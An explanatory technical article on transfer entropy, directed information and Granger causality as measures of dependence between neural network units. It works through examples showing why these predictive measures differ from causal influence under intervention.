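# Transfer entropy between the units of a neural network, and how it differs from causal influence

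## Activation series, uncertainty and prediction: the background

Suppose a researcher has recorded two units of a neural network, X and Y, over many steps and wants to know whether X influences Y. A unit here is any component whose output (its activation) the researcher can record at each step, such as a single artificial neuron, a whole layer of neurons, or an attention head, which is the part of a transformer (the design behind today's language models) that moves information between positions in a text. The researcher may be asking whether X's past helps to predict what Y does next, or whether Y changes when somebody sets X to a chosen value. These two questions can have different answers.

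Transfer entropy measures, in bits, how much the past activity of X improves the prediction of Y's next activity, beyond what Y's own past allows. The physicist Thomas Schreiber introduced it under that name in 2000. Amblard and Michel (2012), in *The relation between Granger causality and directed information theory*, trace the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener, who proposed in 1956 that one signal causes another if its past improves the prediction of the other. Wiener's examples were the morning temperatures in Boston and Albany, and brain waves from different parts of the brain. The economist Clive Granger turned the proposal into a statistical test, now known as Granger causality. Amblard and Michel stress that, despite its name, the test measures a statistical dependence between one signal's past and another's present, and that the result depends on which signals are recorded,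 so adding another signal can overturn it.

The other approach, used by experimenters, infers causes from what happens after a perturbation. Bian and Bollt (2025), in *The problem of infinite information flow*, distinguish it from the predictive approach, but the two are easily confused. *Non-Stationarity Breaks Permutation Surrogates in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes transfer entropy as a measure of "directed predictive dependence" and, in the next sentence, says AI researchers use it to infer "directed influence" between the units of recurrent networks, whose units feed back into their own later steps. Whether that inference is valid depends on exactly what each phrase means.

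### Series and histories

An activation series is the ordered sequence of values that one unit takes. Activations are usually decimal numbers, but a researcher can make them binary by writing 1 ("on") when the activation exceeds some threshold and 0 ("off") otherwise. A five-step series might then be 0, 1, 1, 0, 1.

Call X the source and Y the target. Xₜ is the source's activation at step t, small letters stand for particular values, and the thing to predict is always the target one step ahead, Yₜ₊₁. The target's history of length k is its last k values up to step t:

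yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾ = (yₜ, yₜ₋₁, …, yₜ₋ₖ₊₁)

and xₜ⁽ˡ⁾ is likewise the source's history of length l. If the five values above end at step t, the history of length 3 is (1, 0, 1), newest first. The letters vary between papers, and some use Y for the source and X for the target, so it pays to check which way an author's arrow points.

All the quantities below depend on probabilities. A researcher with a single recording estimates these by counting how often each value or combination of values occurs across time steps. This makes sense only if the probabilities stay the same throughout the recording, an assumption called stationarity.

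### Uncertainty in bits

One pair of units, X and Y, can illustrate most of the definitions. X is on in a random half of all steps. Y is on in a random half of the steps where X is on, and is off in all other steps, so Y is on in a quarter of the steps overall.

Entropy measures how uncertain a unit's value is before anyone looks:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

*Measuring Information Transfer* (Schreiber, 2000) explains entropy as the average number of bits that the best possible code needs per value. X has an entropy of 1 bit, like a fair coin. Y is easier to predict because it is off three-quarters of the time, so its entropy is only 0.81 bits. A unit that never switched off would have an entropy of zero.

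Conditional entropy is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who has seen X:

H(Y|X) = −Σ p(x, y) log₂ p(y|x)

When X is off, Y is always off, so no uncertainty remains. When X is on, Y is equally likely to be on or off, which leaves 1 bit of uncertainty. Each case covers half the steps, so H(Y|X) is 0.5 bits.

The Kullback-Leibler divergence is the price of using the wrong probabilities. Suppose that p is the true distribution and that someone builds a code, or a prediction, on a substitute q. The extra bits per value come to

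D(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log₂ [p(i) / q(i)]

If a unit is on half the time but is encoded with a code designed for a unit that is on a quarter of the time, the code uses an average of 0.21 extra bits per step. Swapping the true distribution p and the substitute q changes this to 0.19 bits, so the divergence is not a distance in the ordinary sense. It is zero only when p and q agree. Bian and Bollt point out that it is infinite when q gives probability zero to something that happens under p, which will matter for networks whose units compute without any randomness.

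### Shared information has no direction

Mutual information is a Kullback-Leibler divergence with a particular substitute. The true distribution is the joint one, p(x, y). The substitute keeps each unit's own frequencies but treats the units as independent:

I(X;Y) = Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))]

The result equals H(Y) − H(Y|X), which is how much seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y. For the example pair, that is 0.81 − 0.5 = 0.31 bits.

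Mutual information is symmetric in X and Y. Seeing Y reduces the uncertainty about X from 1 bit to 0.69, again a drop of 0.31. Mutual information therefore cannot show which unit drives the other. The conditional entropies differ, with H(Y|X) at 0.5 bits and H(X|Y) at 0.69, but this difference doesn't show direction either. Schreiber shows that H(Y|X) − H(X|Y) always equals H(Y) − H(X), so the difference reflects only how variable each unit is by itself.

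The natural fix, which sometimes works, is to add a time lag and compare the source now with the target one step later, I(Xₜ;Yₜ₊₁). *JIDT* (2014), which documents a software toolkit for such measures, includes a demonstration with 100 random bits as the source and the same bits delayed by one step as the target. In a long series of this kind, the two units share no information at the same step. At a lag of one step, they share 1 bit from source to target and none from target to source, so the direction can be read from the lagged values.

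Lagged mutual information fails to measure what the source adds to a prediction when the target's own past carries the same information. *Modes of Information Flow* (2018) gives an example in which the target's next value is the opposite of both the source's last value and its own. Both units alternate in step, 0, 1, 0, 1. The lagged mutual information is one bit in each direction, the maximum for a binary unit, even though the target's own past is enough to predict its next value perfectly.

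Schreiber simulated a row of 100 numbers, each computed from its own last value and that of its neighbour on one side, so influence could travel only one way along the row. At one coupling strength, the row settled into a pattern that repeated every two steps, and the mutual information between neighbours was 1 bit even though no new information was passing between them. At nearby coupling strengths, time-lagged mutual information was above zero in both directions. For the heart rate and breath rate of a sleeping patient, mutual information with a half-second lag was almost the same in both directions.

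As these cases show, a nonzero lagged mutual information does not establish a causal interaction between two variables, because the measure does not exclude the target's own history. Two alternating units with no connection would also produce a nonzero value. *Unravelling the Flow of Information in a Nonequilibrium Process* (2025) still takes a nonzero value to indicate a causal interaction, although it acknowledges this limitation.

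What the researcher needs is a way to count only what the source adds to something already on hand. Conditional mutual information does this:

I(X;Y|Z) = H(Y|Z) − H(Y|X, Z)

The conditional mutual information I(X;Y|Z) is the average mutual information between X and Y within groups of steps that share a value of Z, weighted by group size. If X, Y and Z all record the same fair coin toss, I(X;Y) is 1 bit but I(X;Y|Z) is zero, because Z already determines both X and Y. Transfer entropy is a conditional mutual information in which Z is the target's own past.

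Conditioning can also raise mutual information. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, describes two independent coins and a witness who testifies that at least one of them came up tails. The coins share no information before the testimony, but afterwards a head on one guarantees a tail on the other. If X and Y are the two coins and Z records whether there was at least one tail, I(X;Y|Z) is 0.19 bits. Conditioning on Z can therefore introduce dependence as well as remove spurious dependence.

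### How much of the past is enough

If the target's own past is to be the baseline, somebody has to decide how far back it goes. The Markov property makes the choice precise. A series is Markov of order k if its last k values contain everything that its whole past has to offer about the next one. Lengthening the history then changes nothing:

p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾) = p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾)

and the same holds for every longer history. A unit that repeats its last value nine times in ten, and otherwise flips, is Markov of order 1.

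If the unit instead repeats its value from two steps back with probability 0.9, the order is 2. A history of length 1 is useless because, given only the last value, the two possible next values are equally likely, so the uncertainty is 1 bit. Given the last two values, the uncertainty falls to 0.47 bits.

A baseline that is too short can make a source with no influence on the target appear to contribute information. Suppose that Y follows this rule and that X only copies Y with a delay of one step, so that Xₜ = Yₜ₋₁. If a researcher conditions on Yₜ alone, X will seem to contribute about half a bit about Y's next value. All of that information comes from Y's own past, and conditioning on Yₜ₋₁ as well (k = 2) removes the apparent contribution.

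### Seeing a value and setting it

Every quantity defined so far depends only on frequencies. Pearl, a computer scientist whose work underlies much of the modern theory of causation, calls a concept associational if the joint distribution of the observed variables is enough to define it, and causal if it is not. Entropy and mutual information, conditional or not, are therefore associational. Defining a causal concept requires some description of how the values are produced.

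In a causal graph, each variable is a node. An arrow from X to Y means that X may directly affect Y, and leaving that arrow out amounts to claiming that X has no direct influence on Y. The graph represents a set of equations, one for each variable, that compute its value from its parents (the variables with arrows into it) and from background factors outside the model. If the graph has no loops and the background factors are independent of one another, the joint probability is a product of one term per variable, each conditional on that variable's parents. Two units that feed each other form a loop, but giving each unit a separate node at every time step removes it, with arrows running from Xₜ to Yₜ₊₁ and from Yₜ to Xₜ₊₁.

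An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the equation for X with the constant x and leaves all the other equations alone. On the graph, it removes every arrow into X. P(Y = y | do(X = x)) is the probability that Y = y in the altered model. A researcher who instead observes X = x changes nothing and keeps only the steps at which X happened to have the value x. In a textbook example from Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), *The Effects of Interventions*, hot weather raises both ice cream sales and violent crime. Months with low sales also have less crime, but closing the ice cream shops would not change the crime rate.

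*A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) contains about the smallest binary example of prediction without causal influence. A hidden variable U is a coin toss, and X and Y both copy it. Anyone who observes X = 1 can be certain that Y = 1, but setting X = 1 leaves Y a coin toss, because Y still copies U and setting X doesn't change U.

Prediction and causal influence can also differ without a common cause. In the earlier example, X is on half the time and Y is on in half of those steps. At least three arrangements produce exactly those frequencies, assuming that any influence acts within the step and that each step is independent of the last.

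| How the values come about | Y on, when X is seen on | Y on, after do(X = 1) | X on, after do(Y = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X is a coin toss; Y switches on in half of the steps where X is on | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Y is on in a quarter of steps; X is on whenever Y is, and in a third of the remaining steps | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1 |
| A hidden unit is a coin toss; X copies it, and Y switches on in half of the steps where it is on | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/2 |

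Seeing X on gives the same figure as switching it on only where X drives Y and nothing else connects them. A longer recording of X and Y would not help to tell the arrangements apart, because they all produce the same frequencies. This situation underlies Pearl's rule that any causal conclusion rests on at least one causal assumption that observation alone cannot test. A researcher who can intervene on the network can identify the real arrangement by setting X and then setting Y, because each row of the table gives a different pair of results.

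## Transfer entropy as a departure from the Markov property

A series is Markov of order k when values older than the last k do not improve the prediction of the next one. Schreiber's step in 2000 was to try adding the history of a different unit instead. If the source's history is no help to someone who already has the target's last k values, then

p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) = p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾)

for every combination of histories that occurs. Schreiber calls this the generalized Markov property. Transfer entropy is the size, in bits, of the departure from it.

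### From the property to a number

Take one particular pair of histories, one for the target and one for the source. The left side of the equation is the distribution of the target's next value after that pair. The right side is its distribution after the same target history, averaged over whatever the source was doing. The Kullback-Leibler divergence between them, with the left side as the true distribution and the right side as the substitute, is

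Σ p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) log₂ [p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) / p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾)]

where the sum runs over the target's possible next values. This is the average number of extra bits that somebody pays, after this pair of histories, for encoding the next value without looking at the source.

Some pairs of histories are common and others rare, so the next step is to weight each pair's divergence by the pair's probability and add up the results. The probability of a pair times the probability of a next value given that pair is just the joint probability of all three, which gives Schreiber's definition:

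T(X→Y) = Σ p(yₜ₊₁, yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) log₂ [p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) / p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾)]

The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of two logarithms, and averaging each of them separately produces a conditional entropy:

T(X→Y) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, Xₜ⁽ˡ⁾)

The first term is the uncertainty about the target's next value given only the target's history, and the second is the uncertainty given the source's history as well. By the definition in the previous section, their difference is the conditional mutual information I(Xₜ⁽ˡ⁾; Yₜ₊₁ | Yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾).

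Transfer entropy cannot exceed the uncertainty about the target's next value that remains once the target's own past is known, so it is at most log₂ b bits for a target unit with b possible values, or 1 bit for a binary unit. It cannot be infinite in this case, because the substitute distribution, which ignores the source, is an average over the true distributions and never gives probability zero to something that happens. For continuous activations, transfer entropy can grow without limit as the noise vanishes.

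Transfer entropy is zero exactly when the generalized Markov property holds. If the property holds, every ratio inside the logarithm is 1, so every term is zero. The converse holds because the divergence between two distributions p and q is never negative, and is zero only if they are equal. This follows from the inequality ln u ≤ u − 1, which is true for any positive number u, with equality only at u = 1. If u = q/p, averaging over p shows that the average of ln(q/p), which is minus the divergence, is at most the average of q/p − 1. That average is at most zero because the q's add up to no more than 1. Transfer entropy is an average of such divergences, with a positive weight for every pair of histories that occurs. If it is zero, every divergence is zero, so the two distributions agree after every such pair.

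Both distributions are observed without any intervention in the network. The left side of the property describes the steps at which the source happened to have a certain history. Histories that never occur have no weight in the measure, whatever the target would do after them. The usual wording can obscure this. Schreiber writes that without information flow the source "has no influence on the transition probabilities", and Williams and Beer (2011), in *Generalized Measures of Information Transfer*, likewise say that transfer entropy is zero if and only if the source has no influence on the target's transitions. Both statements are correct if read as statements about frequencies. Lizier and Prokopenko (2008), in *Differentiating information transfer and causal effect*, say more carefully that conditioning on the target's past makes the measure directional, but that it still measures observed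 correlation rather than direct effect.

### A noisy copy

Let X be a series of independent fair bits, and let Y copy X's last value with a 10% chance of error. Take k = l = 1.

Y's own past is useless for predicting Y, because each value of Y derives from a fresh coin toss. The uncertainty given that past is therefore a full bit. Someone who also knows Xₜ can predict Yₜ₊₁ correctly nine times in ten, which leaves

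−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.469 bits.

So T(X→Y) = 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 bits. In the other direction, X's next value is a new coin toss that neither history helps predict, so both conditional entropies are 1 bit and T(Y→X) = 0.

Lagged mutual information would give the same two figures here, since Y's past doesn't help predict Y's next value. The two measures differ when it does. In the row of 100 coupled numbers from the previous section, transfer entropy was zero at the coupling strength where mutual information was 1 bit. Transfer entropy against the direction of coupling was consistent with zero at every strength Schreiber tried.

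Mutual information can also miss a dependence that transfer entropy detects. Schreiber ran a second row in which each number is a mixture of its own last value and its neighbour's, passed through a function that doubles a number below 0.5 and otherwise doubles its distance from 1. He recorded only whether each result was above or below 0.5. The lagged mutual information was consistent with zero in both directions, because the neighbour's effects cancelled out when averaged over the target's own last value. Transfer entropy in the direction of the coupling grew with the square of the coupling strength. The fitted curve gives only about 0.002 bits at a strength of 0.05, but Schreiber averaged ten runs of 100,000 steps each, enough to measure values this small.

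Unlike mutual information, transfer entropy differed by direction in the sleeping patient. It was larger from heart to breath than from breath to heart over a wide range of measurement resolutions. Schreiber adds that both signals could be responding to a common external trigger.

### Choosing the history lengths

The definition does not fix k and l, and the value can depend heavily on both. If k is too short, the transfer entropy from the source can include information that was already in the target's own past, as with the delayed copy in the previous section.

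A short k can also hide a real contribution from X. Suppose X is again a series of fair bits, and each value of Y equals its value two steps earlier, flipped if X's last value was 1. With k = 1, knowing X doesn't help predict Y, because the value that may be flipped is unknown. With k = 2, that value is known, so adding X makes Y's next value certain, and transfer entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit. Lengthening k never raises either conditional entropy, but it can raise or lower the difference between them.

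Lizier, Prokopenko and Zomaya (2008), in *Local information transfer as a spatiotemporal filter for complex systems*, studied the choice of k in cellular automata. Each automaton they studied is a row of binary cells. Each cell computes its next value by a fixed rule from its own last value and those of its two neighbours, so the row amounts to a recurrent network of binary units without noise. Under rule 110, the row settles into a repeating background, and small patterns called gliders travel across it. Researchers had long regarded gliders as the carriers of information in such systems.

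Transfer entropy did not separate the gliders from the background with k = 1, but they stood out clearly from k = 6. In a background that repeats every p steps, predicting a cell's next value takes at most p − 1 of its past values. The background of rule 110 repeats every seven steps, so six are enough here. With k = 16, the high values shrank to the leading edges of the gliders, and a stationary pattern disappeared from the results because its cells could now be predicted from their own past.

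No finite k is strictly correct for that system. Each cell's state depends only on the step before, but knowing that a glider passed the cell long ago still helps predict what is nearby now, and the baseline's only record of that glider is the cell's own history. Similarly, the series of a single unit in a recurrent network may not be Markov of any finite order, even when the whole network is Markov of order 1.

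Cutting off such a long memory at k steps need not cause much error. Santana and Ferreira (2026), in *Concentration of empirical entropy and transfer entropy for non-regular chains*, describe a binary series in which the probability of a one is 2/5 if the last one was an odd number of steps ago and 1/3 if it was an even number. No fixed k is enough, because a run of zeros can always be longer than k. But their formulas imply that the previous ten values are all zero at only about 1% of steps, so k = 10 gives the right probabilities at the other 99%.

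Very long histories require a lot of data. For binary units there are 2ᵏ⁺ˡ pairs of histories, or 131,072 for k = 16 and l = 1. Lizier and colleagues could use histories this long because they pooled 10,000 identical cells over 600 steps, or about 46 observations per pair. Few recordings of a single unit provide that much data. Kirkley (2025) notes in *Transfer entropy for finite data* that sparse counts bias the estimate substantially upward. Unless the researcher has allowed for this bias, a positive estimate is therefore weak evidence that the generalized Markov property fails.

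One practical compromise is to choose the history lengths that minimise the error in predicting each series from its own past, as far as the amount of data allows. *Informative and misinformative interactions in a school of fish* (2017) used this approach.

Transfer entropy can miss an influence when the source's history length, l, is too short. If Y copied the value X had three steps earlier, transfer entropy would be zero for l = 1 and l = 2, and 0.531 bits for l = 3. Schreiber considers l = k and l = 1 the most natural choices and usually prefers l = 1 because it takes less computation. A researcher can keep l short and instead shift the source's history back by a delay u. *Bits from Biology for Computational Intelligence* (2014) cites a proof that, in a system of two series, transfer entropy is highest when u equals the true delay. For the fish, the best delay was 0.12 seconds, a plausible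 reaction time.

*Directed Information* (2026) states that transfer entropy captures the whole dependence on the past only if the target's next value depends on no more than the chosen k and l past values. The monograph treats transfer entropy as a limited-memory variant of directed information, which uses the entire past and also the source's present value.

### Values for single steps

Transfer entropy is an average, and the quantity inside it can be worth having at each step. Lizier and colleagues call it local transfer entropy:

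t(X→Y) at step t+1 = log₂ [p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾, xₜ⁽ˡ⁾) / p(yₜ₊₁ | yₜ⁽ᵏ⁾)]

Here yₜ₊₁ is the target's observed value. In the noisy copy, a step at which Y copies correctly has a local value of log₂(0.9/0.5) = 0.85 bits. When Y makes an error, the local value is log₂(0.1/0.5) = −2.32 bits. Weighted by their probabilities, 0.9 and 0.1, these values average to 0.531 bits.

A negative value means that the source was misleading at that step, because taking it into account lowers the probability given to the actual outcome. In the noisy copy this happens by chance, but another source can also cause it. Lizier and colleagues give the example of a cell in rule 110 when a glider reaches it from the left. Based on the cell's own history (k = 6), its next value has a probability of 0.16. Adding the left neighbour makes that value certain, so the local transfer entropy from the left is 2.65 bits. Adding the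 right neighbour instead, which is still in the undisturbed background, lowers the probability to 0.038, so the local transfer entropy from the right is −2.05 bits.

The average over all steps is never negative, so the misleading steps never outweigh the informative ones. Local values can also exceed log₂ b. A binary unit can receive several bits in one step if the source predicts an outcome that the unit's own past made very unlikely.

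### Adding the past of other units

In a network, X and Y are rarely alone. Schreiber already suggested adding a known common driver to the condition on both sides, which gives conditional transfer entropy:

T(X→Y | Z) = H(Yₜ₊₁ | Y past, Z past) − H(Yₜ₊₁ | Y past, Z past, X past)

The literature has several names for it. Lizier and colleagues call it complete transfer entropy when Z includes every other unit that feeds the target, and apparent transfer entropy when there is no Z. *Information Flows?* (2015) calls it causation entropy when the condition includes the past of one or more further series, and describes its main advantage as showing whether a third series mediates a dependence.

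The noisy copy example extends to such a case. Let Z copy X with a 10% chance of error, and let Y copy Z with another 10%. Two copying steps separate Y from X, and Y differs from X when exactly one of the copies fails, which happens 18% of the time. With l = 2, T(X→Y) is 0.32 bits, although no connection runs from X to Y. Given Z's last value, X provides no further information about Y, so T(X→Y | Z) is zero. *Causal Network Inference by Optimal Causation Entropy* (2014) finds the same problem in larger, tree-shaped networks, where transfer entropy without suitable conditioning indicates many links that do not exist.

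For the cell in rule 110, conditioning on one neighbour changes the other's contribution. Given the left neighbour, the outcome is already certain, so the right neighbour contributes 0 bits instead of a misleading −2.05. Given the right neighbour, the left one contributes 4.7 bits instead of 2.65. The total is the same whichever neighbour comes first, since 2.65 + 0 equals −2.05 + 4.7, but each neighbour's share depends on the order. In a deterministic system, complete transfer entropy is never negative at any step, because the full set of inputs gives the actual outcome a probability of 1.

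Conditioning can therefore raise transfer entropy as well as lower it. In the background of another automaton, rule 18, the apparent transfer entropy from either neighbour to every second cell is zero, while the complete transfer entropy from each is about 1 bit. One neighbour alone reveals nothing about the cell's next value, but both together determine it. Williams and Beer object to reading conditional transfer entropy as the source's contribution without the shared information, because conditioning removes the information the sources share but adds the information that only their combination carries.

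### The Gaussian case and Granger causality

Many units have continuous activations. Integrals then replace the sums, and for Gaussian (normally distributed) values the result is a short formula. Suppose that

yₜ₊₁ = a·xₜ + noise

where x is white, meaning that its values are independent of one another, and the noise is independent of x and also white. A Gaussian value with variance σ² has an entropy of ½ log₂(2πeσ²). Y's own past is no help, so someone who knows only that past faces the full variance of y, a²·var(x) + var(noise). Someone who knows xₜ faces only var(noise). When the two entropies are subtracted, the constants cancel:

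T(X→Y) = ½ log₂ [1 + a²·var(x)/var(noise)]

The fraction is the signal-to-noise ratio. Transfer entropy is 0.5 bits at a ratio of 1, 1 bit at a ratio of 3, and 2 bits at a ratio of 15.

Granger causality compares the errors of the same two predictors, one a regression of the target on its own past and the other a regression that adds the source's past. The usual index, which the econometrician John Geweke defined in the 1980s, is the natural logarithm of the first error variance divided by the second. Barnett, Barrett and Seth (2009), in *Granger causality and transfer entropy are equivalent for Gaussian variables*, proved that for jointly Gaussian series this index is exactly twice the transfer entropy, provided that both use natural logarithms. The proof generalises the calculation above. The conditional entropy of a Gaussian variable is half the logarithm of the error variance of its regression,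 plus a constant, and the constants cancel when one entropy is subtracted from the other. The result also holds when both measures are conditioned on the past of other units, and when source and target are groups of units, with determinants of covariance matrices replacing the variances. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 1, Granger causality is ln 2 = 0.69, and transfer entropy is 0.35 in natural units, which is the same 0.5 bits.

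This equivalence helps in practice because regressions need far less data than counts of histories, and statisticians know how the Granger index behaves in large samples when its true value is zero. As a guide to causes, the index has the same limits as transfer entropy. Barnett and colleagues write that only perturbing a system and observing the consequences can identify its physical causal structure unambiguously.

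The idea of generalising Geweke's index in this way predates Schreiber's paper. Amblard and Michel report that the econometrician Christian Gouriéroux and colleagues did so in 1987, using a Markov model of the two series and Kullback-Leibler divergences between hypotheses with and without influence. In 2001, the physicist Milan Paluš derived an equivalent measure directly from conditional mutual information and described it as an information-theoretic formulation of Granger causality. Santana and Ferreira credit Schreiber and Paluš with introducing transfer entropy independently.

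For non-Gaussian data, a nonzero Granger causality still implies a nonzero transfer entropy, but transfer entropy can be positive when Granger causality is zero. For example, if the target's next value is the square of the source's last value plus noise, and the source is symmetric around zero, the slope of a linear regression is zero and so is Granger causality, while transfer entropy is positive. This cannot happen with Gaussian data, for which *Multivariate Granger Causality and Generalized Variance* (2010) shows that the two linear regressions capture the entire entropy difference. Many artificial neurons clip their negative inputs to zero, so their activations are not Gaussian and a linear test can miss real dependence between them.

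The formula also changes when the source is not white. A slowly drifting source leaves its mark on the target's current value, so the target's own past already contains part of what the source would add. For a linear system with one step of history, Cattafesta, Dawson and Srivastava (2026), in *Correlation-induced suppression of Granger causality and Gaussian transfer entropy*, derive

T(X→Y) = ½ log₂ [1 + (signal-to-noise ratio) × (1 − ρ²)]

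where ρ is the correlation between source and target at the same step. With a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, transfer entropy drops from 0.5 bits to 0.13, even though the coefficient a and the noise are unchanged. In brain scans of ten people at rest, Cattafesta and colleagues found that this overlap reduced the Granger measure by 39% when they conditioned only on the target region, and by 73% when they conditioned on all the other recorded regions as well.

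## Directed information and influence within one time step

Transfer entropy uses only the source's past. Suppose X is a series of independent fair bits and Y copies each bit within the same step. X's earlier bits don't help predict Y's next bit, so the transfer entropy from X to Y is zero, even though X determines Y completely. Directed information, an older measure, also uses the source's present value and is 1 bit per step here. But it is also 1 bit per step from Y to X, so it detects the dependence without showing its direction.

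### Channels with feedback

Directed information comes from communication engineering. At each step, a channel takes an input Xᵢ from a sender and delivers an output Yᵢ to a receiver, usually with some errors. If the channel has feedback, the sender also sees the earlier outputs and can use them to choose the next input. The mutual information between inputs and outputs then overstates what the channel carries from sender to receiver. In an extreme case, each output is a fresh coin toss unaffected by the inputs, and the sender sends it back as the next input. Over five steps the two series share 4 bits, none of which travelled from sender to receiver. *Directed Information* works through an equivalent example, in which the directed information from X to Y is zero.

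Hans Marko began to separate the two directions of information flow in the 1960s. He applied his measures to the behaviour of two monkeys and described a "dictator" pattern, in which one animal's behaviour is harder to predict and also gives more information about the other's next action. *Directed Information and Transfer Entropy* (2021) points out that Marko's measure used strictly earlier values of the source, so it is closer to transfer entropy than to directed information. James Massey added the source's present value in 1990, which suits a channel, where an input affects the output of the same step. He also showed that the largest achievable directed information per step is an upper limit on the rate at which a channel with feedback can carry messages. Gerhard Kramer later developed the theory around the notion of causal conditioning.

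### Causal conditioning and the definition

Xⁱ denotes the source's values from step 1 up to and including step i, and Yⁱ⁻¹ denotes the target's values before step i. The superscripts mark histories, not powers. The value to predict is now Yᵢ.

The ordinary probability of a whole series yⁿ given xⁿ is a product of factors p(yᵢ | yⁱ⁻¹, xⁿ), one per step. Each factor uses all of xⁿ, including values that come after step i. Causal conditioning, written with a double bar, stops at the present:

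p(yⁿ ‖ xⁿ) = ∏ p(yᵢ | yⁱ⁻¹, xⁱ)

Any joint distribution of two series splits into two products of this kind:

p(xⁿ, yⁿ) = p(xⁿ ‖ yⁿ⁻¹) · p(yⁿ ‖ xⁿ)

This factorization is the chain rule of probability, applied in the order x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂ and so on. The first product contains the probability of each x given the earlier values of both series, so it includes any feedback from y to x. The second contains the probability of each y given those earlier values and the present x.

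If X had no influence on Y, the second product would shrink to p(yⁿ). What remains, p(xⁿ ‖ yⁿ⁻¹) · p(yⁿ), is the "no influence" factorization. It still allows Y to influence X. Directed information is the Kullback-Leibler divergence with the real joint distribution as the true one and this factorization as the substitute:

I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σ p(xⁿ, yⁿ) log₂ [p(xⁿ, yⁿ) / (p(xⁿ ‖ yⁿ⁻¹) · p(yⁿ))]

The feedback product cancels, leaving p(yⁿ ‖ xⁿ) / p(yⁿ) inside the logarithm. Both of these are products over steps, so the logarithm is a sum, and averaging it term by term gives Massey's formula:

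I(Xⁿ → Yⁿ) = Σᵢ I(Xⁱ; Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹)

Mutual information has p(xⁿ) where directed information has p(xⁿ ‖ yⁿ⁻¹). The two are therefore equal when Y's past does not help predict X, and otherwise mutual information is larger.

Directed information also sets how fast evidence of a dependence can build up. According to the review by Amblard and Michel, if a researcher uses the best test of the "no influence" factorization among those that rarely miss a real dependence, the chance of a false alarm falls exponentially with the number of steps, at a rate given by the directed information per step. At 0.1 bits per step, the chance after 100 steps is roughly 2⁻¹⁰, or one in a thousand.

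### Splitting off the present

Each term of Massey's sum is H(Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹) − H(Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹, Xⁱ). Subtracting and adding the uncertainty given both pasts splits it in two:

[H(Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹) − H(Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹, Xⁱ⁻¹)] + [H(Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹, Xⁱ⁻¹) − H(Yᵢ | Yⁱ⁻¹, Xⁱ)]

The first bracket is the transfer entropy from X to Y, with the entire past of each unit as its history. The second is the instantaneous exchange, I(Xᵢ; Yᵢ | Xⁱ⁻¹, Yⁱ⁻¹), which measures how much the two present values still depend on each other once both pasts are known. It is a conditional mutual information, so it has the same value in both directions.

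Directed information is a total and grows with the length of the recording, so a comparison with transfer entropy needs a rate per step. In a stationary series of discrete values, each of these conditional entropies can only fall as the past grows longer, and it cannot fall below zero. It therefore settles at a limit, and so does its average over all steps. Dividing the total by n and letting n grow gives

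directed information rate (X→Y) = transfer entropy rate (X→Y) + instantaneous exchange rate

where the transfer entropy rate is the value that transfer entropy approaches as both history lengths grow. The same split holds for continuous activations when the limits exist, but the proof is harder because their entropies can be negative.

A similar step connects all of this to mutual information. The ratio inside its logarithm factors into

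[p(yⁿ ‖ xⁿ) / p(yⁿ)] × [p(xⁿ ‖ yⁿ⁻¹) / p(xⁿ)]

The average logarithm of the first factor is the directed information from X to Y. The second factor uses only Y's past, so it contributes transfer entropy from Y to X and no exchange. In rates per step,

mutual information = T(X→Y) + T(Y→X) + instantaneous exchange

Geweke proved this for Gaussian series in 1982, and it holds for other distributions too. The two directed informations do not generally add up to the mutual information, because their sum includes the exchange within a time step twice.

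### A copy made within the step

In the opening example, Yᵢ = Xᵢ and X is a series of independent fair bits. The pasts of X and Y together leave one bit of uncertainty about Yᵢ. Knowing Xᵢ removes it, so the instantaneous exchange is 1 bit. Neither unit's past helps predict the other unit, so both transfer entropies are zero. The table compares this case with others, in bits per step.

| How the values come about | T(X→Y) | T(Y→X) | Exchange | Directed information X→Y | Directed information Y→X |
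|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X is random; Y copies X's last value | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| X is random; Y copies X within the step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Y is random; X copies Y within the step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Both copy a hidden coin toss within the step | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Gaussian: delayed influence plus shared noise | 0.34 | 0 | 0.74 | 1.08 | 0.74 |

The three same-step arrangements produce identical frequencies, so none of these measures can distinguish them. This problem arises in layered networks, where one layer feeds the next while the network processes a single input. If a researcher records one value per unit for each input, all of the influence falls within one time step. Choosing a different time index can avoid this.

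In the Gaussian row, X is white noise with variance 1, and Y is X's previous value plus its own noise, also with variance 1. Y's noise has a correlation of 0.8 with X's value at the same step. Y has no influence on X, yet the directed information from Y to X is 0.74 bits, all of it exchange. *Relating Granger causality to directed information theory for networks of stochastic processes* (Amblard and Michel, 2009) gives the general result that, with no coupling from Y to X, the directed information rate from Y to X equals the exchange rate.

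They also note that a linear model with correlated noise can be rewritten as one with same-step influence. In the Gaussian example, Y could equally be written as X's last value plus 0.8 times X's present value plus independent noise. The same-step influence can also be reversed, so that X depends on Y's present value. All these versions fit the data equally well.

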